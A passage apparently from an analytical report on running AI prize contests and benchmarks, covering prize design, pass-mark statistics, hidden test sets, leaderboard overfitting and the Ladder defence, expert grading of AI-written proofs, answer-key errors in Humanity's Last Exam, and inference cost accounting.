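| 10 | 1.54 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.59 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.39 |

Suppose entries average 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points. If scores are normally distributed, the organiser can expect a best score of about 55% from ten entries and 65% from a hundred, even if the entrants are no better at elicitation. Each tenfold increase in entries adds less than the one before, unless the distribution has a long upper tail. This happens when a few unusual ideas work far better than everything else, which fairly describes some of the elicitation gains from 2024.

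These figures assume the entries are independent. If every pair of entries has a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1−ρ), because luck shared by all entrants doesn't help any one of them stand out. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of 100 normal entries is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.51, about as good as the best of 16 independent entries. An organiser who hands out a strong template may therefore raise the average score but lower the best one, because the template makes entries more alike.

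Economists' main objection to open entry is that people try less hard when they have more rivals. Each additional entrant lowers everyone else's chance of winning, so they can expect less reward for another week of work. In some models, the ideal number of contestants is two. Terwiesch and Xu accept that effort falls, but they show that the greater variety of solutions can offset the loss and sometimes outweigh it.

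Boudreau and colleagues tested this on TopCoder, a platform where skilled programmers compete to write algorithms. Their data cover 9,661 contests on 645 problems. TopCoder set each problem to several groups of different sizes at once, so the researchers could compare larger and smaller contests on the same problem. They also had every competitor's score and a measure of each one's skill.

The researchers found both effects, which were similar in size. With more competitors, scores fell across the whole distribution, but the best score fell less than the rest. The stronger effect depended on how uncertain the problem was, which the researchers judged by the number of fields of knowledge a solution drew on. Additional competitors did more harm than good on problems with an established method, but on problems that combined several fields they improved the best result and discouraged one another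 less.

These findings are good evidence about programmers, but applying them to AI contests is a guess, because the TopCoder competitors weren't offered prizes for tasks that might be impossible. Still, getting a model to do something no one has yet made it do is highly uncertain, so the findings favour open entry. If the method is already known and the work is mostly careful tuning, a few paid teams may do better.

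If ten teams each have a 30% chance of finding a working method, as in the earlier example, they will all miss it about 2.8% of the time. If a hundred teams enter but each puts in so little work that its chance drops to 3%, they will all miss it about 4.8% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). The larger contest is worse once each team's chance falls below about 3.5%. That is a steep drop from 30%, but a small prize and a crowded leaderboard could cause it.

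### Dividing the money

ARC Prize's $2 million covers several kinds of prize. The amounts below come from its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* and *Paper Prize*.

| Track | Prize | Amount | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Grand Prize | $700,000 | First eligible agent to score 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Top Score | $75,000 | Best five at the end, from $40,000 down to $5,000 |
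| ARC-AGI-3 | Milestones | $75,000 | Best three published entries on 30 June and again on 30 September |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Grand Prize | $275,000 | Highest-rated write-up of a solution |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Progress Prizes | $275,000 | Eight ranked prizes, from $75,000 down to $15,000 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Bonus | $150,000 | First eligible solution to reach 85% |
| Papers | Top Paper | $75,000 | Best three papers |
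| Papers | Outstanding Papers | up to $375,000 | Papers rated above 4.5 out of 5, at ARC Prize's discretion |

Entries close on 2 November 2026, papers are due on 8 November, and ARC Prize will announce the results on 4 December. It will probably award about $775,000 however low the scores are. The other $1,225,000, or 61% of the total, depends on a team reaching a pass mark or on the judges rating papers very highly.

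A prize for the first entrant to pass suits a claim that AI can't do something, because one success refutes it. Taelin and vjeux both chose this form. The organiser pays nothing for failure and learns roughly when the task became possible. But entrants have good reason to hide their progress from one another, and the incentive disappears as soon as somebody wins. We might have learned little about cheaper prompts from the A::B challenge if Taelin had not added a second prize.

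Paying the best entry at the deadline always produces a winner and a score, and the organiser doesn't have to guess in advance how hard the task is. The winning score may be unimpressive. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in 2025 reached 24%, against a Grand Prize mark of 85%. Offering several ranked prizes also gives weaker teams something to aim for. Boudreau and colleagues note that theory favours a single prize when contestants are equally able and don't mind risk, and several prizes when contestants differ in ability and dislike risk. An open contest attracts both hobbyists and professional teams, so the eight Progress Prizes make sense.

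Milestone payments reward the best entries partway through a contest. For ARC-AGI-3, each of the two milestones pays $25,000, $10,000 and $2,500 to teams that publish their code by the milestone date. The organiser sees early which methods work and gets a series of scores over time, and rivals can build on the winners' code.

A leading team may not want to publish its method. Ignoring the smaller prizes, it should take the $25,000 only if publishing lowers its chance of winning the $700,000 by less than 3.6 percentage points (25 ÷ 700). A team with a low score should publish, because it has almost no chance of winning the larger prize anyway. A team that had nearly solved the games would probably do better to keep its method private, even though that is the method the organiser most wants to see.

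A grand prize for passing a threshold can go to the first team that passes it or to every team that has passed it by the deadline. The Netflix Prize of 2006 offered $1 million for software that improved the company's film recommendations by 10%, and 5,169 individuals and teams entered. A large sum attracts attention, and the sponsor may never have to pay it. In 2025, ARC Prize offered $700,000 to be divided among up to five teams that had passed 85% by the end of the contest. Dividing the prize gives other teams a reason to continue after the first one passes, and the organiser may get five working methods instead of one, but each team's share is less predictable. In 2026, the awards for 85% and for 100% go only to the first team. If nobody wins the $700,000 award, it carries over to the next annual contest, and ARC Prize says it intends to do the same with the $150,000 award.

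Terwiesch and Xu recommend paying more for better solutions, which none of these prizes quite does. In their model, this can produce better solutions and more profit for the sponsor than a fixed award. An AI contest could, for example, pay $5,000 for every percentage point above the existing record. A team far ahead of its rivals would then have a reason to keep working, whereas a ranked prize pays it the same whether it wins by one point or twenty. The organiser would need to cap the payments and trust the scoring, since teams could earn more by exploiting flaws in the evaluator.

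The judged prizes reward explanations more than performance. Judges rate papers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, universality, progress, theory, completeness and novelty, all with equal weight. If the overall rating is the average, a paper with full marks on the other five criteria needs an accuracy rating above 2 to exceed 4.5 overall. A working entry with a modest score can therefore win a lot of money. ARC Prize doesn't share the ratings. The winner of the $275,000 ARC-AGI-2 Grand Prize also doesn't need the highest score in that track.

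### Common faults

Vague wording causes trouble even when the pass mark is precise. vjeux asks for an AI that wins "without any prior knowledge", but every large language model knows something about chess, and Gambonanza borrows from chess. He evidently means knowledge of this particular game. "Game-specific logic" is also vague, and he alone will decide what it covers. ARC Prize also makes awards at its sole discretion and can give more or fewer "based on the spirit of the prize". Some discretion is unavoidable because no program can reliably detect expertise hidden in an entry. Entrants would be safer if, before they started, organizers published five or six worked examples of what the judge would accept and reject.

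Organisers also contradict themselves. ARC Prize's 2025 page gave two different deadlines for papers, one week and 48 hours. In 2026, ARC Prize promised the ARC-AGI-2 Grand Prize to "the best open-source solution" in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, but the competition page gives it to the best write-up, which could come from a different team. An earlier draft of that page gave $425,000 to the top scorer and included a $200,000 bonus. A team that relied on the draft would work on its score and neglect the write-up.

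Changing the rules midway is worse, because entrants have already done work. Taelin fixed a real problem when he introduced commit and reveal during the A::B contest, but an entrant who had already posted a prompt publicly couldn't take it back. Changes that only add money do little harm. For example, ARC Prize added five runner-up awards for papers in 2025 because the submissions were so good. ARC Prize makes its larger changes between annual contests, and in 2025 it listed them in a change log.

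vjeux reserves the right to switch to a similar game if Gambonanza's rules and strategies get into models' training data. He was right to announce this at the start, and the reason is sound. But entrants can't inspect the training data of most models, and neither can he. The game is on public sale and the challenge has no expiry date, so the condition will almost certainly come true at some point. Somebody who has spent a month on Gambonanza could then find that the prize is for another game. A fixed review date, with a few weeks' notice of any switch, would protect both sides.

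Finally, the prize may be too small for the work. A team that gives itself a 20% chance of winning the $10,000 first can expect $2,000 on average. At $100 an hour, that pays for twenty hours, before the cost of running the model through a long game repeatedly. Some people will enter for fun or reputation. The A::B prize of the same size was enough because a prompt is quick to write and test, but an agent that learns a whole game from the screen takes much more work to build. Entrants also have to believe that the money will be there. vjeux admits that he may not be able to pay many years from now, which makes his $10,000 worth less to anyone who expects the work to take that long.

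## Building, scoring and publishing the evaluator

Entrants who believe an organiser will pay still have to trust the evaluator that picks the winner. Any evaluator can pass an entry that got lucky, and if its answer key is wrong, it can fail an entry that was right. Before announcing the prize, an organiser can estimate how often luck will decide the result, but finding errors in the answer key takes experts and time.

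### Luck and the pass mark

Taelin's mark of 45 out of 50 in the A::B contest was meant to pick out prompts that solve at least 90% of puzzles. If a prompt solves each puzzle with probability p, and success on one puzzle doesn't affect the next, its chance of passing is

P(at least 45 of 50) = Σ C(50, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 45 to 50,

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k puzzles out of 50. The table gives the result for several success rates. It also covers the mark of 10 out of 12 from Taelin's second prize, and a larger test that he could have run.

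| True success rate | Passes 45 of 50 | Passes 10 of 12 | Passes 180 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | under 0.1% | 25% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 5% | 56% | under 0.1% |
| 85% | 22% | 74% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 62% | 89% | 56% |
| 95% | 96% | 98% | over 99% |

Requiring a score of 45 out of 50 is a poor test of whether a prompt reaches 90%. A prompt with a true rate of exactly 90% fails 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 85% still passes 22% of the time. The same threshold is a much better test of whether a prompt reaches 80%.

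A single entrant with an 80% prompt has a 5% chance of passing. If twenty entrants each have an 80% prompt, the chance that at least one passes without cheating is 1 − 0.952²⁰, or 63%. The chance is somewhat lower if they all get the same 50 puzzles, because their luck is then partly shared. The same arithmetic applies to one person who submits twenty variants of a prompt, which Taelin's rules allowed.

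Taelin's original claim that models would "never" solve the puzzles is still wrong, because solving 80% of them refutes it as surely as solving 90%. But a pass alone is weak evidence that a model can solve 90%.

The obvious remedy is to use more puzzles. With 200 puzzles and a pass mark of 180, a prompt that solves 85% of puzzles on average would pass only 2.5% of the time. The run that won Taelin's second prize cost $2.76 for 12 puzzles, so 200 would have cost about $46, very little compared with a $10,000 prize.

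A prompt whose true success rate is exactly at the mark passes roughly half the time, however many puzzles there are. An organiser who wants to show that the winner does better than 90% therefore has to set the mark above 90%. With 50 puzzles, the mark has to be 49 to keep a 90% prompt's chance of passing below 5%, and a 95% prompt would then pass only 28% of the time. With 200 puzzles, the mark would be 188, and the 95% prompt would pass 80% of the time.

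The organiser can also retest the winner on fresh puzzles. The top score in a large field usually overstates the winner's ability. If twenty prompts that each solve 80% of puzzles are scored on the 50-puzzle test, the median best score is 45. Requiring each prompt to pass a second test with the same pass mark cuts the chance that any of them wins from 63% to about 4.5%. But a prompt that solves 90% of puzzles would then pass both tests only 38% of the time, so it is better to make the retest much larger and give it its own pass mark. The puzzles have to be new because at temperature 0 a model will mostly repeat its earlier answers to the old ones.

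Finally, the organiser should publish a confidence interval with the score. The Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of 79% to 96% for 45 out of 50, 55% to 95% for 10 out of 12, and 85% to 93% for 180 out of 200. The interval should come from the retest, since the organiser chose the winner for doing well on the first test.

### Tasks that entrants never see

A short program can generate millions of different A::B puzzles, but nobody has a program like that for ARC-AGI-2. People wrote every task by hand, and each follows a different rule, so ARC Prize has a limited number of tasks and has to control who sees them.

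*ARC Prize 2025* describes 400 public training tasks, which anyone can study, and two hidden sets of 120 tasks each, one semi-private and one private. The private set never leaves the evaluator. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which means sending the tasks to the servers of the companies that make the models, and it acknowledges that this carries some risk of leakage.

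In the 2025 contest, the live leaderboard used the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize ran the entries on the private set once, after submissions had closed, and awarded the score prizes based on that result. Entrants could spend seven months adjusting their programs to the live scores without learning anything about the 120 private tasks used to award those prizes.

A set of 120 tasks is small for this purpose. Reaching the 85% mark meant solving 102 tasks, and a system with a true success rate of 80% on such tasks would do that about one time in ten. Fourth and fifth place scored 6.67% and 6.53%, a difference of about a sixth of one task (a task can have several test grids, so presumably entries got partial credit). Both places paid $5,000, so their order did not affect the prize money.

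Having two hidden sets also lets the organiser check for overfitting, which means adapting an entry so closely to the tasks in one test that it does worse on others. An entry that does well on the live set and badly on the private one has probably overfitted. But scores on two sets of 120 tasks can easily differ by chance. For a system that solves 24% of tasks, the winning score in 2025, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, so a drop of less than about 11 points is only weak evidence of overfitting.

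Hidden tasks stop entrants from memorising the answers, but not from practising on tasks that closely resemble them. The winning team in 2025 made heavy use of synthetic data, which is training material that a program generates. This was within the rules and arguably good engineering, but it makes the score weaker evidence that the system can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem. *ARC Prize 2025* makes a similar criticism of commercial models. It considers their reasoning tied to how well their training covered a subject, and describes the result as a new form of contamination.

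### Learning from the leaderboard

Most contests show entrants a score after each submission, and entrants use it to decide what to try next. Teams in ARC Prize 2025 made 15,154 submissions, or about ten each. Suppose a team submits ten versions of a system, and each version can solve 20% of such tasks. On 120 tasks, luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points. If the versions' luck were independent, the best of the ten would score nearly 26% on average. Real versions share much of their luck, so the gain would be smaller, but the team would still be choosing between equally good versions by luck.

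Entrants can do more damage by combining information from many scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a contest where each hidden answer is 0 or 1. The attacker submits lists of random guesses, keeps the ones that got at least half the answers right, and takes a majority vote of those lists on each item. These lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages.

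In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 hidden answers. By a rough calculation, 500 random submissions would lower the apparent error from 50% to about 42%. The attacker has learned nothing about the problem, and the vote was right only half the time on another 8,000 answers that the leaderboard didn't use. The attack wouldn't work directly on ARC-AGI-2, where a random grid is almost never right, but entrants who keep whichever prompt or setting scored best are doing a weaker version of it.

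Blum and Hardt's defence is an algorithm called the Ladder, which limits how often the leaderboard gives new information. It scores entries by error rate, so lower scores are better.

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 0.01. The leaderboard starts with no score.
2. When a submission arrives, the evaluator calculates its error on the hidden tasks but does not show it.
3. If the error is lower than the best one on display by more than the step, the leaderboard displays it, rounded to the nearest step. This becomes the new best.
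4. Otherwise, the leaderboard displays the old best again.

Suppose the leaderboard shows a best error of 0.30 and changes only when a submission lowers that error by at least a step of 0.01. A submission with an error of 0.295 leaves the display at 0.30, and the entrant learns only that the improvement was too small to count. A submission with an error of 0.284 changes the display to 0.28. Since errors lie between 0 and 1, the display can change only about a hundred times. An entrant who submits thousands of random guesses sees the same number almost every time.

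A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates the step from the submissions' results. It compares the new submission with the previous best task by task, calculates the standard deviation s of the differences, and requires an improvement of more than s/√n, where n is the number of tasks. For example, suppose a new agent solves nine of 120 tasks that the old one missed, and misses three that the old one solved. The improvement is 5 points and the threshold is about 2.9, so the leaderboard shows the new score. If the agent gains seven tasks and loses five, the improvement is only 1.7 points and the leaderboard keeps the old score. This is a lenient test, and Blum and Hardt call their use of it mainly heuristic.

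The Ladder's advantage grows with the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack can produce an error in the displayed score proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions. With the fixed-step Ladder, the worst error grows no faster than the cube root of log(kn)/n. If n is 4,000 and an attacker goes from 100 submissions to 10,000, √(k/n) becomes ten times larger, while the cube root rises by about 11%.

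These guarantees require a lot of hidden data. For 120 tasks and 100 submissions, the cube-root expression is about 0.43, where 1 is the largest possible error. An organiser with 120 tasks could still use the Ladder as a sensible rule for ignoring tiny improvements, but shouldn't claim that it guarantees an accurate score.

Blum and Hardt also ran their Ladder algorithm on real submissions to a Kaggle contest. Entrants had to predict the quality of photographs, and 200 teams made 1,830 submissions. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard, because there had been little overfitting to prevent. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is sometimes mild because entrants use the leaderboard only to check whether a new version clearly beats their old one, which is in effect the Ladder's rule.

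The same data show that a leaderboard's ranking may not reflect real differences between submissions. Blum and Hardt compared the top submission on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine, using 8,400 answers that had not influenced the ranking. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that only the submissions in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the top one.

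The Ladder assumes that nobody enters under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the hidden data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. An organiser who keeps one Ladder for each team therefore has to check identities. Blum and Hardt's alternative keeps one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard and doesn't assume that each entrant uses only one name. Scoring the final entries once on unseen tasks, as ARC Prize does, is simpler and protects the prize money whatever happened on the live leaderboard.

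### Proofs that only experts can check

A program can check an answer against a key, but experts have to read mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose, because two correct proofs of the same statement may have almost nothing in common.

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research for people to try with AI. They had already solved the questions, with proofs of roughly five pages or less, but had never put the answers on the internet or mentioned them in a talk. In February 2026 they published the questions with encrypted answers. They invited anyone to try the questions with AI and ideally share a complete transcript, then released the answers about a week later. They had no formal grading scheme and said the set should not count as a benchmark.

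OpenAI responded with an unreleased model that it said might have solved five of the ten. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that OpenAI's researchers had prompted the model along the way and had not kept clear records of the transcripts. OpenAI later said it had a technique for getting similar results without human help, but had tried it on only one of the proofs.

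The Stack describes the prompting as rule-breaking, which seems too harsh, because the organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules about how people took part. The missing records are a more serious problem. Experts could still check the five proofs, since their correctness doesn't depend on who wrote them. But without the records, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the researchers only told the model to keep going or pointed it towards the key idea. The claim is decent evidence that experts working with this model could produce proofs worth reading, but much weaker evidence of what the model could do alone.

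For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, required each entry to be a program that called publicly available models. Each program received ten new problems at once and had 24 hours to return its solutions, with no further interaction. The organisers ran each program on a fresh rented server and retrieved the logs, which provided the transcripts. The requirement to use publicly available models excluded unreleased ones, like the model behind OpenAI's earlier claim.

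Four systems took part. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and academic teams entered three harnesses. The organisers recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, and replaced the systems' names with random animal names. Two or three referees read each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or not worth saving. The top two ratings counted as a pass.

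A flawed proof could pass if it needed only minor revisions, so the organisers defined "minor" for the referees. A gap was minor if the referee was confident that a competent specialist could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction. The organisers also ruled that a comprehensible and correct proof should pass however badly it was written. Any organiser with human judges needs definitions like these, because two experts can mean very different things by "mostly correct".

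For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. On two others, the best attempt needed major revisions, and on the tenth, in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress. The total of seven combines the results of four systems, so it doesn't show how many problems any one of them could solve. Ten problems are too few for a precise score. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval for seven out of ten would run from 40% to 89%. The Princeton team that built one of the harnesses also reported that technical faults had corrupted its run.

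The referees found weaknesses that a quick reading could miss, so someone who checked only whether a solution looked professional would have passed too many. The solutions often worked through the routine steps in detail and rushed the hardest one, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the result. Several solutions to one problem followed its author's earlier paper almost line by line, including the labels, without citing it.

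The organisers had also screened the candidate problems by giving several models, including GPT-5.5 at high reasoning settings and Claude Opus 4.7, up to 30 minutes on each. The models solved none of the ten problems that made the final set. About a month later, stronger systems solved seven of them. Much of that difference comes from the elicitation and from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which the organisers could not use for screening because its available terms did not prevent the provider from keeping the data.

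OpenAI and Anthropic donated to First Proof, which creates a possible conflict of interest. The organisers say the companies attached no conditions and none of the money pays the editors. The people who contributed problems agreed not to work for AI companies during the project. The organisers planned a third round for August to October 2026.

An organiser could also measure the referees' error rate by putting the human proof, retyped in the same format, among the AI solutions. If a referee rejected it, the organiser would have reason to recheck that referee's other verdicts.

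### Paying for questions that models fail

First Proof's contributors wrote problems that had come up in their own work. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 academic questions, used a bounty to collect questions that models at the time got wrong. Its organisers offered $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

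Contributors first had to try their question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If the answer was a short exact string, every model had to get it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers.

This filter also selects questions with wrong answer keys. If the contributor's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter.

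Suppose, as a made-up example, that 5% of 70,000 questions have a wrong answer key and that models fail on 15% of the sound ones. Nearly all of the 3,500 questions with wrong keys pass the filter, along with 9,975 sound questions. The total is about 13,500, close to the real number, and 26% of those questions have wrong keys, about five times the original rate. If the models were better and failed on only 5% of the sound questions, just over half of the questions that passed would have wrong keys.

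The 5% is invented and the 70,000 attempts presumably include repeated tries at the same question, so this is not an estimate for Humanity's Last Exam. Human review should also have removed many of the errors. But reviewers did not have to verify the full explanation of an answer if that would take more than five minutes, and the questions were supposed to require graduate-level expertise. By contrast, ARC Prize made sure that each ARC-AGI-2 task had been solved by at least two ordinary people.

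Later audits disputed many of the answers. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading in light of published research. One example was a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, with oganesson as the answer. Scientists have made only a few oganesson atoms, and predictions suggest it would be a solid.

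The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam ran their own audits, in which experts reviewed samples of questions and the original authors could reply. Experts disputed 15.4% of the public set and about 18% of a biology, chemistry and health subset. If one reviewer's objection were enough to count a question as disputed, the subset's figure would be 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. The disagreement about the error rate is therefore partly about how many experts have to object. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

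In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They approved 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. They counted ambiguous wording and faulty notation as defects, so these numbers don't mean most answers were wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong.

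Those gains warrant some caution because the researchers work at Alibaba, some of them on the team that makes the Qwen models, and they used AI models to help check the answers. An auditor who looks harder at questions where models disagree with the key will find more errors that count against models than errors in their favour. However, experts made the final decisions, and the gains are in the direction the filter would lead one to expect.

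Errors in the answer key also limit the score that a good model can get. If 15% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that knows every correct answer should score about 85%. A much higher score would be a warning sign that the model has seen the key, because that is the easiest way to reproduce its errors.

After the release, the organisers offered a bounty for error reports, removed questions whose answers were easy to find by web search, and planned a regularly updated version. It would be better to find the errors before paying contributors. A second expert could solve each question without seeing the contributor's answer, and the organisers would pay the contributor only if the answers matched or the contributor could explain the difference. If two experts spent two hours each on a question at $100 an hour, checking 2,500 questions would cost $1 million, twice the prize pool, so an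 organiser with less money should buy fewer questions.

### What to publish, and when

Readers can check a contest better if they can see its tasks, code and logs. But anything on the open internet may end up in the training data of later models, so the organiser has to decide whether the benefit of each release outweighs that risk.

| What to publish | When | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Sample input, answer format and scoring rule | First day | Almost nothing |
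| Evaluator code, without hidden tasks | First day | Entrants may find bugs to exploit, or report them |
| Program that generates fresh tasks | After the deadline | Developers can train models on unlimited examples |
| Winning prompts and harnesses | After the deadline | Later models may have read the method |
| Complete logs | When the tasks retire | Logs usually contain the tasks and often the answers |
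| Hidden tasks and answer key | When the tasks retire | Nobody can use them as a hidden test again |

The first row matters most to entrants, such as the one in the A::B contest whose prompt relied on a missing tag. Publishing the evaluator's code early is riskier, but if the tasks are hidden, the code reveals little beyond what entrants need to know. An organiser who worries about exploits can offer a small reward for reporting them.

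A program that generates tasks is more sensitive than it looks because, together with an automatic check, it gives a developer the tasks and scores needed for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries many tasks and whatever earned a high score is strengthened. Abouzaid and colleagues similarly point out that FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, is suitable for training because a program can grade its short answers.

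Organisers can keep tasks hidden and still prove that they haven't changed them. They can publish a hash of the tasks and answers on the first day, as the A::B entrants did with their prompts, and release the files when the contest ends. This prevents an organiser from swapping in harder tasks after seeing the entries.

Even testing a model can reveal the tasks to its developer. When the First Proof mathematicians tested their first set of questions on commercial models, they turned off the option to share data for training, but Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. For the second set they used a service with no data retention, which ruled out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. An organiser who wants to test every leading model will usually have to accept some exposure, and should keep a separate set of tasks that doesn't have to be exposed.

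The hardest decision is whether to publish the logs, since they are the best evidence of how a system got its answers. If the tasks have to stay hidden, the organiser can show the logs to an independent reviewer, or run the winner on a few extra tasks and publish those logs in full. On 10 June 2026, five days after the referees' meeting ended, First Proof's organisers released the second set of problems with the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the code and the logs. Anyone can now check the verdicts, but the ten problems can no longer be used as a hidden test. The organisers estimate that a typical mathematician creates and solves only a few such problems a year.

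## Limiting and reporting the cost of inference

A contestant can often raise a score by spending more on inference, which means running a trained model. The model can reason for longer, or try each task hundreds of times and choose among its answers. An organiser therefore has to decide how much an entry may spend, and anyone comparing two scores has to know what each one cost. The logs of a contest entry usually record how many tokens the model read and wrote, which is what its provider charges for.

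### From tokens to dollars

Providers charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes, both usually quoted per million:

bill = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

By this formula, the run that won Taelin's prize for the cheapest A::B prompt cost $2.76 for 12 instances, at $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million tokens written.

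Cost per task is the bill divided by the number of tasks attempted, here $0.23. Cost per solved task is the bill divided by the number of tasks solved, or equivalently the cost per task divided by the success rate. If the run got exactly the ten right answers the prize required, each one cost $0.28.

An organiser who publishes a cost per solved task should always put the success rate next to it, because the two can give very different impressions. According to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 1.3% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.004 per task, and a panel of people averaged 60% at $17. The cost per solved task was therefore $0.31 for the model and $28 for the people. The model looks about ninety times cheaper, but it failed almost 99% of the tasks, so its answers would be useless to anybody who couldn't check them.

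When a model reasons at length, output usually makes up most of the bill, because providers charge for the reasoning as well as the answer. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a task from ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning. Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000. At $14 per million output tokens, OpenAI's price for GPT-5.2, 96 tokens would cost about a tenth of a cent and 138,000 would cost $1.93.

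### Caps, prizes for cheapness, and plots

An organiser can cap what each entry spends by limiting its tokens. Taelin allowed 8K tokens in the prompt and 32K in the answer, so 50 instances could cost at most about $126 at the prices above.

ARC Prize capped the computing entrants could use in its 2025 contest. The *ARC Prize 2025* competition page valued the computing allowed on Kaggle at about $50, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the same budget for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 per task. But the competition page also mentions an efficiency of about $2.50 per task, which would come to $300 for 120 tasks. These figures conflict, so an entrant planning a budget would have had to ask which one applied.

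ARC Prize limits spending on its leaderboard to $10,000 per run, or about $83 for each of 120 tasks. It runs each system once. People who submit their own systems may call commercial models, but the run must finish within 12 hours. ARC Prize reimburses up to $2,500 for a verified high score. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* explains that reimbursing less than the spending limit encourages entrants to make their code cheaper to run.

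A cap on inference spending protects the organiser's budget and makes scores easier to compare. But a failure under a cap shows only that the system couldn't do the task for that much money, and an entrant already below the cap has little reason to spend less.

A prize for the cheapest pass gives entrants a reason to economise. Taelin's $2,500 prize led contestants to look for cheaper models as well as shorter prompts. After the deadline, choltha, whose award led to the dispute over a cheaper run, reported a correct answer from Gemini 1.5 Pro. He said it cost less than Claude 3 Sonnet, which had repeatedly failed when he tried it. One correct answer doesn't show that Gemini would have passed, but he might never have tried it without a prize for the cheapest pass.

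Such a prize also rewards gambling. Contestants ran Taelin's evaluator themselves, so one could have made a prompt cheaper but less reliable, rerun it until it passed, and reported only that run. Even a prompt that solves 70% of problems will pass about a quarter of the time by solving at least 10 of the 12. The organiser can prevent this by retesting the cheapest few entries and ranking those that pass by their cost on the retest.

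ARC Prize plots each system's score against its cost per task on its leaderboard, so it doesn't have to choose between cheap systems and accurate ones. Lines connect results for the same model at different reasoning levels, and they typically flatten at higher levels. The most notable systems are those that no other system beats on both score and cost, a set economists call the Pareto frontier. The plot leaves out any system that cost $10,000 or more to run, and some of the costs shown are provisional estimates.

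A plot like this can also include models that ran under different conditions. The Decoder reports that François Chollet accepts companies using different settings on ARC-AGI-3, provided they clearly state the settings and the cost. Resources other than money are also worth plotting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes the cost of computing from the number of actions a player needs, so a model can play efficiently and still be expensive to run.

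### The price of a better harness

Poetiq, a small AI company, built a harness for ARC-AGI-2 that repeatedly refines a model's attempt at a task using feedback. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq announced its results on 20 November 2025. ARC Prize later verified them. The harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%.

The table compares NVARC with other systems from about the same time. The figures come from *ARC Prize 2025*, TechTalks, eWeek, ARC Prize (2025) and *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. NVARC was scored on the private tasks, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the rest.

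| System | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, the 2025 Kaggle winner | 24% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | $5.85 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 | $171 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 | $57 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 | $29 |
| Human panel | 60% | $17 | $28 |

The harness increased the cost per solved task from about $2.60 to $57, but even $57 understates the price of the improvement, because it averages in the tasks that Gemini 3 Pro could already solve cheaply. On 100 tasks, the bare model would solve 31 for $81, and the harness would solve 54 for $3,100. The additional 23 tasks cost $3,019, or about $131 each. In general,

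cost of each additional solved task = (difference in cost per task) ÷ (difference in success rate)

which here is $30.19 ÷ 0.23.

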